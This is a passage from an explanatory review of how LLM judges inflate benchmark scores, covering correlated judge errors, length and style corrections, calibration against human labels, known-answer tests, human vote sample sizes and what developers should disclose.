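The second judge has to be competent, and a consistency check doesn't establish that. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models graded 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their grades correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the figures might differ for better answers.

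### Why more judges add little

Comparing two judges' scores misses a bias they share, because it raises both scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement between judges indicates agreement with people. Five LLM judges from different companies and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| Rubric | Between judges | Between people | Judge with person |
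|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The figures are correlations between pairs of raters. On the first two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high. Most of this gap disappeared on task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met stated requirements. A second judge is therefore more informative about a gain in following instructions than about a gain in style, where most of the suspected inflation lies.

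Adding more judges does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.44 votes, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. These were classification questions, not chats, but the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

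Running the same judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that replacing a single run of a small Qwen3 model with a vote over five runs raised accuracy on one human-labelled dataset only from 46.3% to 48.2%. It also found that using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

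A developer could instead learn how much weight to give each judge. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten judges that each applied a different rubric. The learned combination explained 57.8% of the variation in preference scores, compared with 49.8% for a simple average and 35.3% for the best single judge. But the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a professor and a child. The result shows that a combination of judges can predict another model's scores, and any bias the judges shared with that model would have improved the fit.

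A second judge is least useful when the same exploit works on both judges. For example, Liu and colleagues' Llama student scored highly with GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 had played no part in the student's training. A large disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a gain is real.

### Adjusting for length and style

If the suspected bias is something measurable, such as answer length, a regression can estimate its effect and remove it without any new verdicts. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on instruction x as

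P = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The logistic function is the σ in the DPO formula. The first two terms, the θs, are the general strengths of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

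The adjusted win rate is the fitted model's average probability of a win over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a language model would win 40% of contests at equal length, its answers are longer than the baseline's by s, and φ_m is 0.8. Ignoring the instruction term, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 to the log-odds, which raises the raw win rate to about 55%. Setting the length term to zero brings it back to 40%.

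The correction works well against deliberate padding. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the March 2024 leaderboard and Snorkel's tuned Mistral down eight. It also increased the rank correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

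A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. A naive regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ_m reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

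The arena's style control uses the same idea, but corrects for voters' tastes instead of a judge's. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes adding four features to the arena's Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then rescaled. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in the rescaled length feature would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 56%.

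| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Hard-prompts rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Voters had therefore rewarded style enough to move some models by a dozen places. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added emoji counts and positive or negative tone to the list of features.

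Adjusting scores for length and style removes more than bias, because people also like some length and formatting. To measure inflation, a developer should therefore subtract the raw gain in human votes from the raw gain on the benchmark. Subtracting the adjusted gains instead measures only the inflation that remains after accounting for length and style.

Length can also be a sign of quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't separate the two effects. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that length correlated with human scores at 0.79 on a set of machine-written summaries. After adjusting for length, the method recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that corrections can also hide real improvement by turning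 moderate differences in quality into ties.

A regression corrects only for the features someone thought to include, which is the more serious limitation for tuned models. Length and formatting explained little of the Llama student's success on Arena-Hard v2.

### Calibrating a judge with human labels

Calibration doesn't require anyone to name the feature behind a bias. It requires pairs of answers that people have already compared, so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes in each direction. Li and colleagues define

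Error Bias = N(judge picks target, people picked other) / N(people picked other) − N(judge picks other, people picked target) / N(people picked target)

where N counts pairs and the target is the side the judge may favour. If the judge wrongly picks the target in 30% of the pairs it should lose, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the pairs it should win, the Error Bias is 18 points. Zero means that both mistakes are equally common, not that the judge is accurate. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time in both directions also scores zero.

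Li and colleagues took pairs from three human-labelled datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge, and tried five corrections.

| Method | What changes | Error Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Warning prompt | The instructions tell the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge explains its reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase | A model rewords the text before judging | 18.7 |
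| Auto-calibration | One correction, estimated from held-out pairs, applies to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | The correction comes from held-out pairs similar to the case at hand | 7.3 |

Telling GPT-4 to be fair didn't help, which fits the finding that judges can't recognise their own students' answers. The contrast between the last two methods suggests that the bias varies a lot by context, so one average correction is too large in some contexts and too small in others. Li and colleagues don't report the number of pairs or the margins of error for this test. The differences of one or two points may be noise, though the drop to 7.3 probably isn't.

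It is less clear which bias they reduced. Their main text describes pairs that include an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Their appendix instead describes pairs with one answer from GPT-4 and one from its student, and distinguishes the "target" from the student. If the appendix is right, Error Bias measures GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its student's, which is self-preference rather than preference leakage. A clean test for preference leakage would compare GPT-4's students with unrelated models and treat the student as the target.

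Error rates can also correct a win rate directly. Let q1 be the share of a model's true wins that the judge recognises, and q0 the share of its true losses. If people prefer the model in a share p of contests, the judge's win rate is

w = p × q1 + (1 − p) × (1 − q0)

Rearranging gives

p = (w + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose the judge gives a tuned model a 64% win rate, with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.65. The corrected win rate is 0.29/0.55, or about 53%, so most of the model's apparent lead over 50% was inflation.

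The error rates must come from the tuned model's own answers, because tuning towards a judge changes them. If the developer had used the untuned model's answers and found that the judge was right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect ones, the same formula would give 0.44/0.60, or 73%, raising a score that was already inflated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any calibration shared across models and to report how much the judge's accuracy differs between the models they compare.

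Other recent work handles the uncertainty in the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for a corrected estimate and a method for choosing which answers people should label. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the error rates from a small labelled set and uses them in a test that controls the rate of false alarms. These methods let evaluators use many of the judge model's verdicts with only a few human labels, but they need fresh labels for every newly tuned model.

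### Tests with known answers

Developers can test whether a model has improved on tasks with known answers, instead of correcting its preference score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety and has 152,380 items. The paper uses SOS-Bench and Arena-Hard to evaluate versions of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

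| Data used before DPO | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie model gained about 199 rating points on Arena-Hard, but its knowledge score fell, as it did in the other two cases. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. This is too strong for safety, since the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also gained five points on safety.

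They then altered the Magpie model's answers to see what the judge, GPT-4o-mini in this test, would penalise. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic reduced it by 96%. This is good evidence that the judge weighs tone far above accuracy. Their finding that style grades correlated almost perfectly with overall grades is weaker evidence, because the same judge gave both, and its overall assessment of an answer may have determined the style grade.

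None of this measures inflation, because people may share the judge's priorities. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that arena scores correlated at only 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard's correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.51, but with only eight models the difference is weak evidence. A model that learns to explain things more clearly may deserve its extra votes even if it answers no more factual questions correctly. SOS-Bench can show what tuning has damaged, as the maths scores did for SimPO, but it can't replace human votes.

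### Human votes on a sample

The most direct check is to ask people to compare the tuned model's answers with those of its starting model, without saying which is which. If n people each judge a different prompt, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, or about 34 rating points, for 400 votes and a result near 50%. Suppose the judge prefers the tuned model in 70% of contests and people prefer it in 50%. The 20-point difference is about four times the margin, so the inflation is clear. If the judge's figure were 53%, 400 votes would be too few to distinguish three points of inflation from none. A study needs about 2,200 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

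Comparing the two versions directly takes fewer votes than measuring each against a benchmark's baseline. With 400 votes for each version against the baseline, the margin on the difference between the two win rates is about 7 points, and this takes twice as many votes as a direct comparison with 400. Several votes on the same prompt add less information than the same number of votes on new prompts. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a study with 2,200 different prompts would need another source.

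In Awuni and colleagues' study, two annotators with graduate training agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Dropping the disputed pairs widens the margin of error to 6 points. It can also distort the result, because the remaining pairs are the ones that are easy to judge. Counting disagreements as ties avoids this distortion.

A judge can reduce the number of human votes needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. An evaluation that needs 400 votes without a judge would therefore still need at least 200 with one.

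Developers who can host a model can test it in the arena itself. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), developers can test unreleased models anonymously, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be ranked. A developer could enter the starting model and the tuned model together, so that both get the same mix of visitors and prompts.

Arena's *Product Changelog* announces AutoEval, a faster substitute for human voting that has been available since July 2026. It ranks new models using reward models trained on millions of arena preferences. Because these preferences come from people, AutoEval should avoid some of the shared bias in ordinary judges. It is still a proxy that developers could over-optimise, and Nemotron-70B shows that a reward model trained on human choices can produce large benchmark gains that voters hardly notice. AutoEval is probably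 best used to choose which models to put to a human vote.

### What developers should disclose

Outsiders rarely have the starting model, so they depend on what the developer publishes. The most useful thing a developer can disclose about training data is which models wrote the answers, including those in any public dataset. Preference leakage persists through an intermediate model, so readers can't tell from "trained on open data" which judges are unrelated to the model being scored.

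For preference tuning, readers need to know who or what labelled the pairs. If a reward model did, they also need to know where its own training labels came from, since many of ArmoRM's, for example, came from GPT-4. Scores for the starting model, from the same judge with the same settings, let readers calculate the gain from tuning.

Choosing among versions of a model can also inflate its score. If a developer scores 20 equally good versions on Arena-Hard and reports the best, chance alone can add up to about two points, given the benchmark's usual margin of error. The gain is larger if the versions also differ in how well they suit the judge. A reader therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested and what measure it used to choose between them. The reader needs the same information about selection after training, such as Snorkel's use of PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers.

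*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends that evaluators state whether a score is raw or corrected, describe the calibration data and its size, and explain which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

Arena tightened its rules after a dispute over disclosure. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Arena's current rules require a developer who releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. But developers may still test several private versions, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised,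 and the rules don't require them to publish how many.

When developers don't disclose which models theirs learned from, outside researchers can't tell which models belong in the test group and which in the control group. This is partly why Li and colleagues checked only Vicuna on the public leaderboards. They suggest that a classifier could estimate from a model's answers how closely that model is related to a judge. Their BERT classifier could tell three known student models apart. But nobody has shown that a classifier can identify an unknown model's teacher among dozens of candidates, some of which learned from one another.

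Even careful developers can't disclose everything. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used separate models to supervise training and to evaluate the results, but acknowledges that "leakage-free" describes only the experiment, not the models' pre-training data. Chatbots wrote much of the recent web's text, so a base model may have learned some of a judge's style before its developer chose any fine-tuning data.
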